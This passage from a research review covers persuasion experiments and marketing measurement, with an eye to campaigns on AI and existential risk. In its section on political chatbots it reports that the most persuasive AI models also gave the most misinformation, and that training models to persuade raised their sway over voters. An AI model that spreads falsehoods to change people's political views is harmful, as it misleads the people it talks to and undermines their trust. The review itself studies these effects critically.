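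They also compared two races in North Carolina, one for governor and one for a seat on the state's Supreme Court, for which the ballot listed no parties. Canvassers left leaflets about these races at the end of some visits. The leaflets raised support for the court candidate by 0.18 standard deviations (about 9 points) and for the candidate for governor by 0.07. The theory predicts a larger effect in the court race, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

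### Political adverts

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) asked whether small average effects hide large ones. For instance, an attack advert might win over Republicans but repel Democrats, and so appear to have no effect. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current presidential adverts or an advert for car insurance. In total, they tested 49 political adverts in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

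The adverts moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 moving by one step. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Attack adverts did about as well as positive ones. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and whether or not the race in a state was close.

Coppock and colleagues point out that a few of these experiments would have been misleading on their own. One advert in May appeared to move opinion almost half a point in the wrong direction, and one in October appeared to move it more than half a point in the right direction. If journals had published only the striking results, theorists would have tried to explain why October was different.

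*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed a complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on a commercial testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. It found small but meaningful differences in how well the adverts persuaded people, and the usual theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which adverts would do best. Since practitioners also predict badly, the only dependable way to find a better advert is to test it. Testing helps rich campaigns most, because they can show the better advert to more people. Suppose a typical advert persuades 1% of viewers and the best of a tested batch persuades 1.5%. With 10,000 viewers, the better advert persuades 50 more people, which would hardly pay for the test, but with 10 million viewers it persuades 50,000 more.

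### Why unfamiliar issues are easier to move

In John Zaller's model of how people answer surveys, a new argument has less effect on someone who has already heard many. Suppose Denise has heard one argument for compulsory safety tests on AI and one against, and her support is the share of arguments in favour. A new argument in favour raises her support from 50% (1 of 2) to 67% (2 of 3). If she has heard 20 arguments for a presidential candidate and 20 against, another one in favour raises her support for the candidate only from 50% to 51%.

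*The As-If Machine* tested software that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. In an experiment on cuts to science funding, the exercise moved the policy attitudes of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations more than a story written by experts did. Among people who knew more, the difference was close to zero. In a second experiment, on protecting satellites from hackers, the average difference was 0.54 standard deviations. That subject was much more obscure; news outlets had covered science funding about 30 times as much in the previous two years.

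This is fairly good news for campaigns about AI or engineered pathogens. Most people have heard few arguments about how to regulate either, so these campaigns are more like ballot measure campaigns than presidential ones. People know more about nuclear weapons, though perhaps not about nuclear winter.

But opinions that are easy to change are also easy to change back. If Denise hears one argument against safety tests after the one in favour, she returns to 2 out of 4, where she started. Researchers who test a message about AI before the industry and the parties have campaigned on it may be measuring the largest effect it will ever have. Early on, a campaign may achieve the most by keeping the issue from becoming associated with a party, since Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that persuasion becomes very difficult after that.

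### How quickly the effects fade

Even before party loyalties take hold, an effect may not last. Kalla and Broockman collected the few studies that measured the same campaign twice:

| Campaign | Soon after contact | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Letters about candidates for state legislatures | +3.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Television adverts for Rick Perry, candidate for governor of Texas | +5.4 points | −0.2 points |
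| Visits about the 2016 Senate race in Ohio | +0.12 standard deviations | 0.00 |

The effect of the Perry adverts disappeared within a week. The later estimates for the letters and visits are imprecise, so a modest effect of either might have survived. But all three estimates fell to about zero, which would be quite a coincidence if none of the effects had really faded.

Opinions on policies seem to last longer. In the experiment on college fees for illegal immigrants, Chen and colleagues found that support rose by about 13 points, but only about 5 points of that rise remained roughly a month later. That is about 38% of the rise, compared with 57% of the effect on their index of three questions. The index counts any movement along the scale, while the support figure counts only people who move into agreement, many of whom presumably only just agreed.

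If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every week, its half-life (the time it takes to fall by half) is

half-life = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln (starting effect ÷ remaining effect).

For the fall from 13 points to 5 over five weeks, the half-life is 5 × 0.69 ÷ 0.96, or about 3.6 weeks. For the index, it is about 6 weeks. At either rate, less than 1% of the effect would remain after a year. That estimate is probably too low, because people may forget most of a message quickly and then keep the rest for a long time. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish steady decay from a quick drop followed by a plateau. A third survey after six months would help, and the difference matters a great deal to a campaign whose bill may not reach a vote for two years.

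To cope with fading effects, campaigns can advertise just before a decision, though in elections that is when contact works worst. They can also repeat the message, which costs more and may tire people of it, or look for a kind of persuasion that fades less.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a long doorstep conversation in which the canvasser asks what the voter thinks, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories before making an argument. Broockman and Kalla tested it in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), a field experiment with 501 voters in South Florida. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. It also increased support for a nondiscrimination law, even after voters had heard arguments against the law.

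Their *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020) tested which part of a deep canvassing conversation mattered. Canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in three experiments. In the first, conversations about immigrants that contained only arguments had no effect, but otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories changed attitudes for at least four months. The change was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

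The effect may last because of the personal story rather than the conversation. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from this research, telling it to listen, show compassion and respond to objections. It changed minds no more durably than the teacher's video, although the teacher could only describe students he had known and could not hear the viewers' own stories. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot was bad at canvassing.

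If stories matter most, existential risk is an awkward subject for deep canvassing. A voter can remember being treated as an outsider and connect that with how a transgender neighbour might feel, but she has no comparable memory of extinction. Canvassers might instead ask about a time when a machine or a distant institution made a decision she could not challenge. Such conversations would also be expensive, since one canvasser can manage at most a few dozen a day.

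### Climate messages in 63 countries

A megastudy tests many interventions at once on people drawn from the same pool, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran one in 63 countries and reported it in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people to a control group or to one of 11 interventions proposed by experts, then measured four outcomes, one of them through a tedious task that participants could do to have real trees planted.

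| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel psychologically closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort spent on planting trees | None | – |

A different intervention had the largest effect on each of the first three outcomes, and several interventions reduced the effort people put into planting trees. Each group had about 5,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The effects were largely limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change.

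A campaign needs to decide what outcome it wants before it chooses a message. One that judged these messages by how often people shared them would have chosen the one that provoked negative emotions, with no reason to expect more support for policy or more effort. The same applies to AI, because the article that raised the most alarm in Johanna's experiment had no such lead in winning support for a regulator.

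### Making a distant risk feel close

The success of the letters to future generations suggested an easier version, in which AI writes the letter and people only read it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on American parents. Some read a letter from an unnamed person in 2050, and others read one that appeared to come from their own child, using the child's name, age and home town. Each letter came in two versions, one from a future in which the public had supported climate policies and one from a future in which it had rejected them. A control group read a plain report about the same two futures.

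Compared with the report, the letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.54 to 0.63 points. They did not detectably change support for a package of climate policies. The child's letter changed it by −0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range of −0.25 to 0.14. Participants also received a 50-cent bonus that they could donate to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was three or four percentage points higher with the letters than with the report, but this difference could be due to chance.

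People who read the letters also thought the good future was less likely than people who read the report did. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result suggests one reason a moving story might fail to persuade. A vivid description of a world that solved the problem can sound too good to be true, and people who doubt that a remedy will work have less reason to support it.

The experiment's two groups may not have been comparable because of how Powdthavee and colleagues chose whom to analyse. They had planned for 1,000 people per group but kept only those who passed quality checks and opened both versions of the text, which left 659 in the report group and 480 in the child's-letter group. Parents who persisted with a strange letter from their child may have differed from those who persisted with a report. The researchers had announced the exclusion rule in advance, so they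 did not choose it to suit the results, but this does not remove the risk of bias.

The As-If Machine requires more effort from its users. A participant first answers questions about her life, and the software writes the opening of a story in which, for example, hackers attack satellites on an ordinary day. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the software suggests the next few words whenever she pauses. The two experiments had 1,007 and 894 participants. Control groups read a story by experts or used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

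| Effect of the exercise, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the risk, compared with the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling close to the risk, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

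The exercise made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly changed attitudes only about satellites. The researchers also used different policy questions in the second experiment, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. They measured the effects only immediately after the exercise, so nobody knows whether any of them lasted a week.

The participants' comments may be more useful to a campaign than the average results. Many said they hadn't realised how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card. Others found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. A story about AI that ended in Denise's kitchen could have the same problem, so it would need to show her how the disaster came about and which law might have stopped it.

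### Chatbots that argue about politics

AI can also persuade people itself. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people in three countries talked to a chatbot that promoted one of the two main candidates in a national election.

| Election | Candidate | Effect on voting intentions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
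| | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

*Difference in the share who said they would vote for the candidate, between people whose chatbot promoted that candidate and people whose chatbot promoted the rival.*

These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so the effect of one chatbot compared with none is smaller. Support for Harris, for example, rose by 2.1 points during conversations with a chatbot that favoured her. That is still much more than Kalla and Broockman found for visits and leaflets. But Lin and colleagues asked about voting immediately after the conversation, which participants had agreed to have. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The effects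 were smallest in the United States, where almost every voter already had a firm opinion of Trump.

Chatbots seem to persuade people partly by presenting facts. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after conversations with the ordinary chatbot, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. The restriction made no clear difference for Carney or either Polish candidate, so the result for Poilievre isn't conclusive on its own.

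Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither tailoring a message nor turning it into a conversation made it much more persuasive than a single generic message.

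The most persuasive chatbots gave people the most information but also the most misinformation, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A campaign about existential risk would be foolish to accept more misinformation in exchange for persuasiveness, because its case depends on people trusting experts about something they cannot check for themselves, and one invented statistic could discredit a great deal of accurate work. Opponents could also call the chatbot biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who had reason to think a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to talk to one again.

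Chatbots have probably improved since most of these experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters because most chatbot experiments have measured only opinions, not actions.

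### What is lost when people must choose to talk

Unlike a television advert, a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it. To measure how many would, Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people $1 to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.88%) typed at least two statements to the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues assumed that each conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 points, as in their survey experiment. For a video advert on YouTube they assumed 0.05 points, since most viewers would be waiting for something else to start. On these assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as persuasive as an advert. But only 0.88% of people who see the invitation have the conversation, so the average effect per person invited is 0.044 points, slightly less than the advert's.

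Chen and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than video adverts depends heavily on their estimate that an advert has an effect of 0.05 points. They asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer, partly because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion, but made no such reduction for chatbots. With the median answer, the advert would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, compared with at least $48 for the chatbot. Their calculation therefore can't show which method costs less.

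People who accept an invitation to talk about extinction will probably also be more interested in it than most. A campaign could use a chatbot to deepen their commitment and suggest what they can do, and use adverts to reach everyone else.

### A worked example: from people reached to minds changed

Suppose a charity wants to increase support for compulsory safety tests on AI, and its advert reaches a million people once each. The table compares three versions of the campaign. All the rates are assumptions borrowed from Chen and colleagues' work on other issues.

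| | Video, middle case | Video, worst case | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the advert (assumed) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who receive the message (assumed) | 100% | 100% | 0.88% |
| Immediate effect in a survey experiment (assumed) | 13 points | 13 points | 13 points |
| Share of that effect that survives in real life (assumed) | 14% | 1% | 100% |
| **Extra supporters immediately** | **18,200** | **1,300** | **about 1,140** |
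| Share of the effect left after five weeks (assumed) | 5/13 | 5/13 | 5/13 |
| **Extra supporters after five weeks** | **7,000** | **500** | **440** |

For the middle case, the calculation is

1,000,000 × 0.13 × 0.14 × 5/13 = 7,000.

Practitioners told Chen and colleagues after the 2024 election that a thousand views cost $50. At that price, the video would cost $50,000, or about $7 for each remaining supporter in the middle case and $100 in the worst case. Google's figures are lower, at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would cut both costs per supporter by at least five-sixths.

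The largest uncertainty is how much of the effect remains in real life. The result is fourteen times larger if 14% remains than if 1% does. Changes to the charity's script would probably matter less. The assumed 13-point effect may also be too high or too low for AI, because it came from a video about college fees that people were paid to watch. An opponent's advert could reduce the effect further, and it might fall to almost nothing if the parties took opposite sides on safety tests.

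Most of the 7,000 supporters would do nothing. If 1% of them wrote to their representative, which is another assumption, the campaign would have produced 70 letters. A state legislator might notice 70 letters from a single district, but the same number spread over the whole country would go unnoticed.

The charity could not easily check the result with an ordinary survey, because detecting a difference of 0.7 points would take about 82,000 people in each group. It could instead randomly choose which areas see the advert and compare how they vote. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did this with online adverts that American voters saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. For an issue that isn't on the ballot, the charity could count the letters representatives receive from each area.

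## Commercial marketing methods and the measured effects of advertising

Companies have far more money than charities and far more practice at buying people's attention. American firms spent about $256 billion on advertising in 2019 (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, 2021). Campaigners can borrow many of these companies' methods, but the most careful studies suggest that advertising increases sales less than advertisers tend to believe.

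### A marketer's work, step by step

In 1993, California's milk processors hired the advertising agency Goodby, Silverstein to stop a long decline in milk sales. The resulting "Got Milk?" campaign is a useful model for campaigns about existential risk because it promoted milk in general rather than one brand, much as they promote a cause rather than one charity.

The agency began by asking volunteers to go without milk for a week. It learned that people hardly think about milk until they run out with a bowl of cereal in front of them. Asking for their opinion of milk would not have revealed this, since most people already agreed that it was good for them. A charity working on AI could ask volunteers to write down every decision a machine made about them in a week. The charity would probably learn more about where AI affects their lives this way than by asking whether they worry about extinction.

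Next, the marketer divides the public into segments and chooses which to target. The milk campaign focused on people who already drank milk and might drink more, and largely ignored those who disliked it. A campaign about engineered pathogens might similarly start with nurses, who have worked through an epidemic.

Positioning means choosing what a product should stand for compared with its rivals. Earlier adverts had presented milk as healthy, which put it in competition with every other healthy drink. "Got Milk?" presented it as the drink that goes with biscuits. AI safety tests could be presented as a brake on technology, or as the kind of inspection that lifts and aircraft already have to pass. Denise can't send out a school bus until it has passed inspection, so the second version might seem obvious to her.

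Creative work turns the position into something people will watch. In the first "Got Milk?" advert, a history enthusiast loses a radio quiz because nobody can understand his answer. His mouth is full of peanut butter and he has run out of milk. The joke is also the argument for buying milk, so viewers who remember one remember the other. An advert about AI might show an assistant that follows a family's instructions exactly and ruins their holiday. The advert would still have to connect the ruined holiday with catastrophe, and the joke might not help with that.

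According to Shapiro and colleagues, advertisers buy as much as 80% of American television advertising well in advance, often through agencies that buy in bulk at a discount. Last-minute slots usually cost more. This system suits a biscuit company planning for Christmas better than a charity that wants to time its advertising to a committee vote on AI but doesn't yet know the date.

Marketers test adverts before spending their whole budget. Meta and Google offer A/B tests, in which the platform shows two adverts to different users and reports which did better. Braun and Schwartz (2025) explain in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* why the results can mislead. They imagine a landscaping company with one advert about sustainability and another about beautiful gardens. The platform's algorithm looks for the most likely customers for each advert, so it may show the first to people who enjoy the outdoors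 and the second to people interested in home decor. The winning advert may have done better only because of its audience. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues point out in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academics who use these tools have the same problem, because the platforms do not assign adverts to people at random.

If a charity tested an advert about jobs against one about extinction in this way, the platform might show the second mostly to science fiction fans, and it might do better. Braun and Schwartz think that is acceptable if the charity only wants to know which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings. The result would be a poor reason to use the extinction message in a leaflet for everyone in Ohio. To compare the arguments themselves, the charity would need a properly randomised experiment.

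The last step is repetition. The median brand studied by Shapiro and colleagues spent $10.5 million a year on television advertising, and the median weekly amount of advertising was enough for the average household to see a brand's advert about once every three weeks, all year round. A charity whose video reaches a million people once each gets no such repetition. Shapiro and colleagues assumed, in line with earlier research, that 90% of an advert's effect carries over from each week to the next, which gives a half-life of ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9, or 6.6 weeks. The effect of the video about college fees had a half-life of four to six weeks, so a single advert in spring would probably have little effect on a vote in November.

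Milk sales in California rose in the year after the "Got Milk?" advertising campaign began. But there was no control group, and milk consumption in the country as a whole kept falling.

### Narrow targeting or broad reach

Marketers disagree most about targeting and positioning. Philip Kotler, whose textbook *Marketing Management* first appeared in 1967, helped make segmentation, targeting and positioning the core of what business students learn. On this view, people want different things, so a company should choose the customers it can serve best and give them a reason to prefer its product.

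Byron Sharp, director of the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, an Australian marketing research centre, attacked this approach in *How Brands Grow* (2010). He argues that brands grow mainly by finding more buyers, most of them occasional, and hardly at all by making existing buyers more loyal. Suppose that 20% of households buy a big shampoo brand, on average 2.5 times a year, and 4% buy a small one twice a year. For every 100 households, the big brand sells 50 bottles a year and the small one sells 8, mainly because the big brand has five times as many buyers. Each of them buys only 25% more often. Marketers call this pattern double jeopardy because a small brand has fewer buyers and they are also slightly less loyal.

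Sharp therefore wants companies to reach everybody who might buy their type of product. At a conference covered by Mi3, an Australian trade publication, he warned advertisers against targeting only "the susceptible". He says a brand should have mental availability, meaning that it comes to mind when people are about to buy, and physical availability, meaning that it is easy to find and pay for. He thinks it matters more to give a product a colour, shape or character that people recognise at once than to give them a reason to think it is better. His colleague Jenni Romaniuk, quoted in another Mi3 article, says that most organisations spend their money on arguing as though buyers already had them in mind, when their real problem is getting buyers to think of them.

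The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Why you won’t find Ehrenberg-Bass talking about mass awareness* says that the institute favours "smart targeting" and that mental availability is different from awareness. Sharp's preference for broad reach also applies to established brands. Critics think his laws describe how big brands keep their share of a market that barely changes, but explain little about how those brands became big. His ideas have still spread widely, and WARC, a marketing information service, calls them central to how many brands now operate.

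Mental availability is very close to salience, so a campaign that followed Sharp would try to connect AI safety with moments when Denise is already thinking about politics or machines, such as an election, a local dispute about a data centre, or a news story about a chatbot. It would keep the same symbol and phrase for years and persuade other charities to use them too. For physical availability, it might offer a button that finds her representative and opens an email. A follower of Kotler would probably spend the money on the segments that Trippenbach and colleagues found most ready to act, rather than on Denise.

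Sharp's argument for reaching occasional buyers is somewhat weaker here. A company earns money from someone who buys one bottle of shampoo a year, but a campaign gains nothing from someone who thinks about AI once a year, unless she does so while voting. A small charity that needs fifty persistent callers in one senator's state should therefore target people likely to call. Broad reach makes more sense for a well-funded coalition that wants the public to be ready when an accident happens, since nobody knows in advance who will be angry.

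### Building a brand and asking for a sale

Les Binet and Peter Field, two British advertising analysts, focus more on how quickly advertising works. In *The Long and the Short of It* (2013), they distinguish brand building, which makes a large audience familiar with a brand and fond of it over several years, from sales activation, which prompts people to buy now. Activation produces steep rises in sales that soon fade, while brand building produces slower growth that lasts. They recommend spending about 60% of a budget on brand building and 40% on activation. A commentator in Mi3 regards brand building and activation as Sharp's mental and physical availability under other names, although Sharp has attacked the 60:40 rule.

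The evidence for the 60:40 ratio comes from about a thousand case studies that advertising agencies entered for awards. Agencies enter campaigns that went well and write up the results themselves. Suppose that 1,000 companies each spent 60% of their advertising budget on brand building, and that the 100 whose sales rose most entered the awards. An analyst reading the entries would see 100 successes with a 60:40 split, but not the 900 other companies that made the same choice. Comparing entries with one another is safer, but it still can't show how unsuccessful campaigns divided their money.

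The distinction is more useful to campaigners than the ratio. A charity could spend years familiarizing people with AI accidents and their remedies, then ask them to phone their representatives in the two weeks before a vote.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

Shapiro and colleagues matched television advertising with sales in more than 12,000 American shops between 2010 and 2014. Their 288 brands were mostly well-known groceries and household goods. The adverts were not randomly assigned, but where and when they ran depended a good deal on chance. A company that wants to advertise in Cleveland in a particular week may find the slots there full and those in Columbus cheap. The researchers compared places and weeks where the amount of advertising differed for reasons like these, after allowing for local tastes, seasons and trends. As a check, they compared shops on either side of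 the boundary between two television markets, and got almost the same results.

They expressed the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014, so doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. They could not distinguish two-thirds of their estimates from zero. Reviews of earlier published studies had reported averages above 0.15, perhaps partly because journals prefer striking results. In a large set of experiments from the 1980s, which that bias probably did not affect, the average for established products was 0.05.

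The median brand sold $341 million worth of goods a year and spent $10.5 million on television advertising. Raising that spending by 1% would cost $105,000 and increase sales by 0.014%, or about $48,000. A company that keeps 30% of its sales as profit would gain about $14,000, so it would lose 86 cents of every extra dollar spent. This calculation is crude because it combines medians, but Shapiro and colleagues' own estimate is very close. They found that advertising in a given week lost the median brand 88 cents on the dollar and made money for only 12% of brands.

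Stopping advertising altogether would not necessarily be better. About a third of the brands did better than if they had never advertised, and the estimates for more than half of the brands were too uncertain to tell. AdExchanger, a trade publication, also objected that advertising may let a company charge higher prices, a benefit the study did not focus on.

These were established products, so the results may not apply to new ones. An advert about nuclear winter might easily have a larger effect than one for a familiar soup, just as campaigns on unfamiliar issues have larger effects than presidential campaigns.

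### Customers who were coming anyway

Online companies can follow a customer from advert to purchase, but this doesn't show whether the advert caused the purchase. eBay used to pay search engines to show its adverts to people who had typed "eBay" into the search box. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped doing this on some search engines, 99.5% of the clicks it lost came back through the free search results.

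The three economists then tested adverts for other search terms, such as types of product, by switching them off in some parts of the United States and leaving them on elsewhere. A simple analysis of spending and sales had implied a return of more than 4,000%. The experiment measured a return of −63%, so eBay lost 63 cents of each dollar it spent. The adverts did bring in some new and occasional customers, but most of the money was spent on regular customers who would have bought anyway. A charity that pays to appear whenever someone searches for "AI safety petition" may be making the same mistake.

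Facebook runs experiments that avoid this problem. It randomly assigns some users to a control group, and whenever the advertiser would have won the auction to show one of them an advert, it shows the runner-up's advert instead. Advertisers who don't use a control group usually compare people who saw the advert with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues tested this method in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), using 15 campaigns for which they also had experimental results. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

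*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared the true lift (the percentage increase in an outcome that an advert caused) with estimates from two of the best available methods. It used 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user.

| Outcome | Lift in the experiment | Estimate from machine learning | Estimate from matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
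| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as putting an item in the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

*Median across experiments.*

Neither method came close, even with so much information. Facebook chooses who sees an advert partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see it already differ from other users. If a charity reports that people who watched its video were twice as likely to sign a petition, the reason may be only that the algorithm showed the video to people who were already likely to sign.

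The effects measured in the experiments also shrink at each step, as McGuire's chain would suggest. A charity with similar results that judged its advert by website visits would see a median lift of 29%, but the advert might get only 5% more people to do what the charity wanted. If 1% of people would have done so without the advert, a 5% lift raises that to 1.05%.

### Why returns are so hard to measure

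Random assignment removes this bias, but even with it, advertisers often can't tell whether an advert paid for itself. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached more than a million people.

Their calculation uses a typical retail campaign of about two weeks. The adverts cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of whatever people spend. The average person spends $7 during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a great deal. Suppose the retailer wants a 25% return. It needs a profit per person of

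$0.14 × 1.25 = $0.175,

and therefore extra sales of

$0.175 ÷ 0.5 = $0.35.

That is 5% of average sales, which would be an excellent result. But measured in standard deviations it is only

$0.35 ÷ $75 = 0.0047.

With N people in each group, the expected size of the effect compared with its standard error is

t = √(N ÷ 2) × 0.0047.

A million people in each group would give a t-statistic of 3.3, large enough to detect the effect reliably. With 100,000 in each group, it would be 1.04, and the retailer would fail to detect the effect of this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

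By the rule of 16 ÷ d², the retailer needs about 735,000 people in each group to detect whether the adverts had any effect on sales. To learn whether they made money, it has to distinguish extra sales of 35 cents from the 28 cents at which it would break even. That difference of 7 cents is a fifth of the 35 cents it had to detect in the first case, so it needs 25 times as many people, or about 18 million in each group.

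Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably detect any effect from a campaign that broke even. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median range of uncertainty around the return is more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50% loss and a 50% gain.

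Comparisons without random assignment cannot detect such small effects. In another of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advert costs half a cent to show and each sale brings a profit of $30, so the advert pays for itself if it produces one extra sale per 6,000 showings. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, that difference would be 600 times as large as the advert's effect, and even a difference of a tenth of a point would be six times as large. Yet in 2008 the president of comScore, a large measurement company, called it "straightforward" to compare the purchases of people who had and hadn't seen an advert, and reported improvements of 300%.

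### Social marketing

In the early 1950s, the psychologist G. D. Wiebe asked why nobody could sell brotherhood the way companies sell soap. Kotler and Gerald Zaltman took up the question in *Social Marketing* (1971), which gave the field its name. They thought good causes relied too much on advertising and neglected the product, the price and the place of sale. In a vaccination campaign, for example, the product is the vaccination, the price includes time off work and a sore arm, and the place is the clinic, whose opening hours might keep people away however good the advertising is.

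The "truth" campaign against teenage smoking is probably the best-known success. It began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000, funded by the tobacco companies' legal settlement with the American states. Its planners knew that most teenagers already understood that smoking kills. Many smoked to feel independent, and adults telling them not to smoke only made it more attractive. The campaign therefore encouraged them to rebel instead against the tobacco companies, which had lied to them. In one advert, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the 1,200 people smoking killed every day.

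Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the "truth" anti-smoking campaign in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2005. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. It fell further in areas that had received more of the adverts, and the researchers attributed about 22% of the decline to the campaign, or roughly 1.6 percentage points and 300,000 fewer young smokers. David Holtgrave and colleagues later put the campaign's cost at $324 million, which works out at about $1,080 for each smoker prevented.

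These figures need some caution because nobody randomly chose which areas saw more adverts, and cigarettes became much more expensive in the same years. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for prices and other differences between areas, but the studies of Facebook show that such adjustments can fail badly. One of Farrelly's co-authors was also the president of the foundation that ran the campaign. But advertisers cannot aim a national television campaign at individual teenagers who were about to give up smoking anyway, so the bias is probably much smaller than it is online.

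The US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign cost more and seems to have achieved nothing. Congress gave it nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004. For their 2008 evaluation, Robert Hornik and colleagues interviewed thousands of young people up to four times over several years. They found that 94% of young people remembered seeing at least one anti-drug advert a month, but those who saw more of them were no less likely to use marijuana, and in some analyses they were more likely to start. One explanation the researchers considered is that so many warnings led teenagers to think everybody else was taking drugs.

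The two campaigns show that reaching nearly everybody with professional adverts for years does not guarantee any effect. "truth" may have worked because it offered teenagers an identity, whereas the government's adverts mostly gave them something to avoid, but comparing two campaigns about different drugs can't establish that.

### What carries over to existential risk

A charity can adopt audience research and controlled testing almost unchanged, and Kotler and Zaltman's attention to price and place is at least as useful. In their sense, the price of Denise's email includes the effort of finding the right official and working out what to say, and the doubt about whether anyone will read it. Reducing that effort and doubt may produce more emails than a better advert would.

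Counting results is harder for the charity because reducing extinction risk produces no sales. It can count emails instead, but these vary just as much. If 1% of people write, the standard deviation is about ten times the average, the same ratio that Lewis and Rao found for retail sales. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.05% would take more than 600,000 people in each group. The charity's advantage is that it starts with very few emails. An established shop can hardly hope to double its sales with an advert, but a campaign on an obscure subject might double its emails, and about 2,400 people in each group would be enough to detect that. Even then, the emails matter only if they help to change a law, and that effect is hard to measure because a law passes only once and for many reasons.

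Commercial marketing also relies on the buyer getting something, such as milk to drink. Someone whose email helps to prevent a catastrophe won't notice any difference. It is therefore encouraging that the anti-smoking campaign "truth" didn't rely on promising teenagers healthier lungs. It offered them membership of a group and the chance to annoy an opponent, which they could enjoy immediately. Campaigns about existential risk can also offer company and a sense of purpose, though they have to find people who want them.

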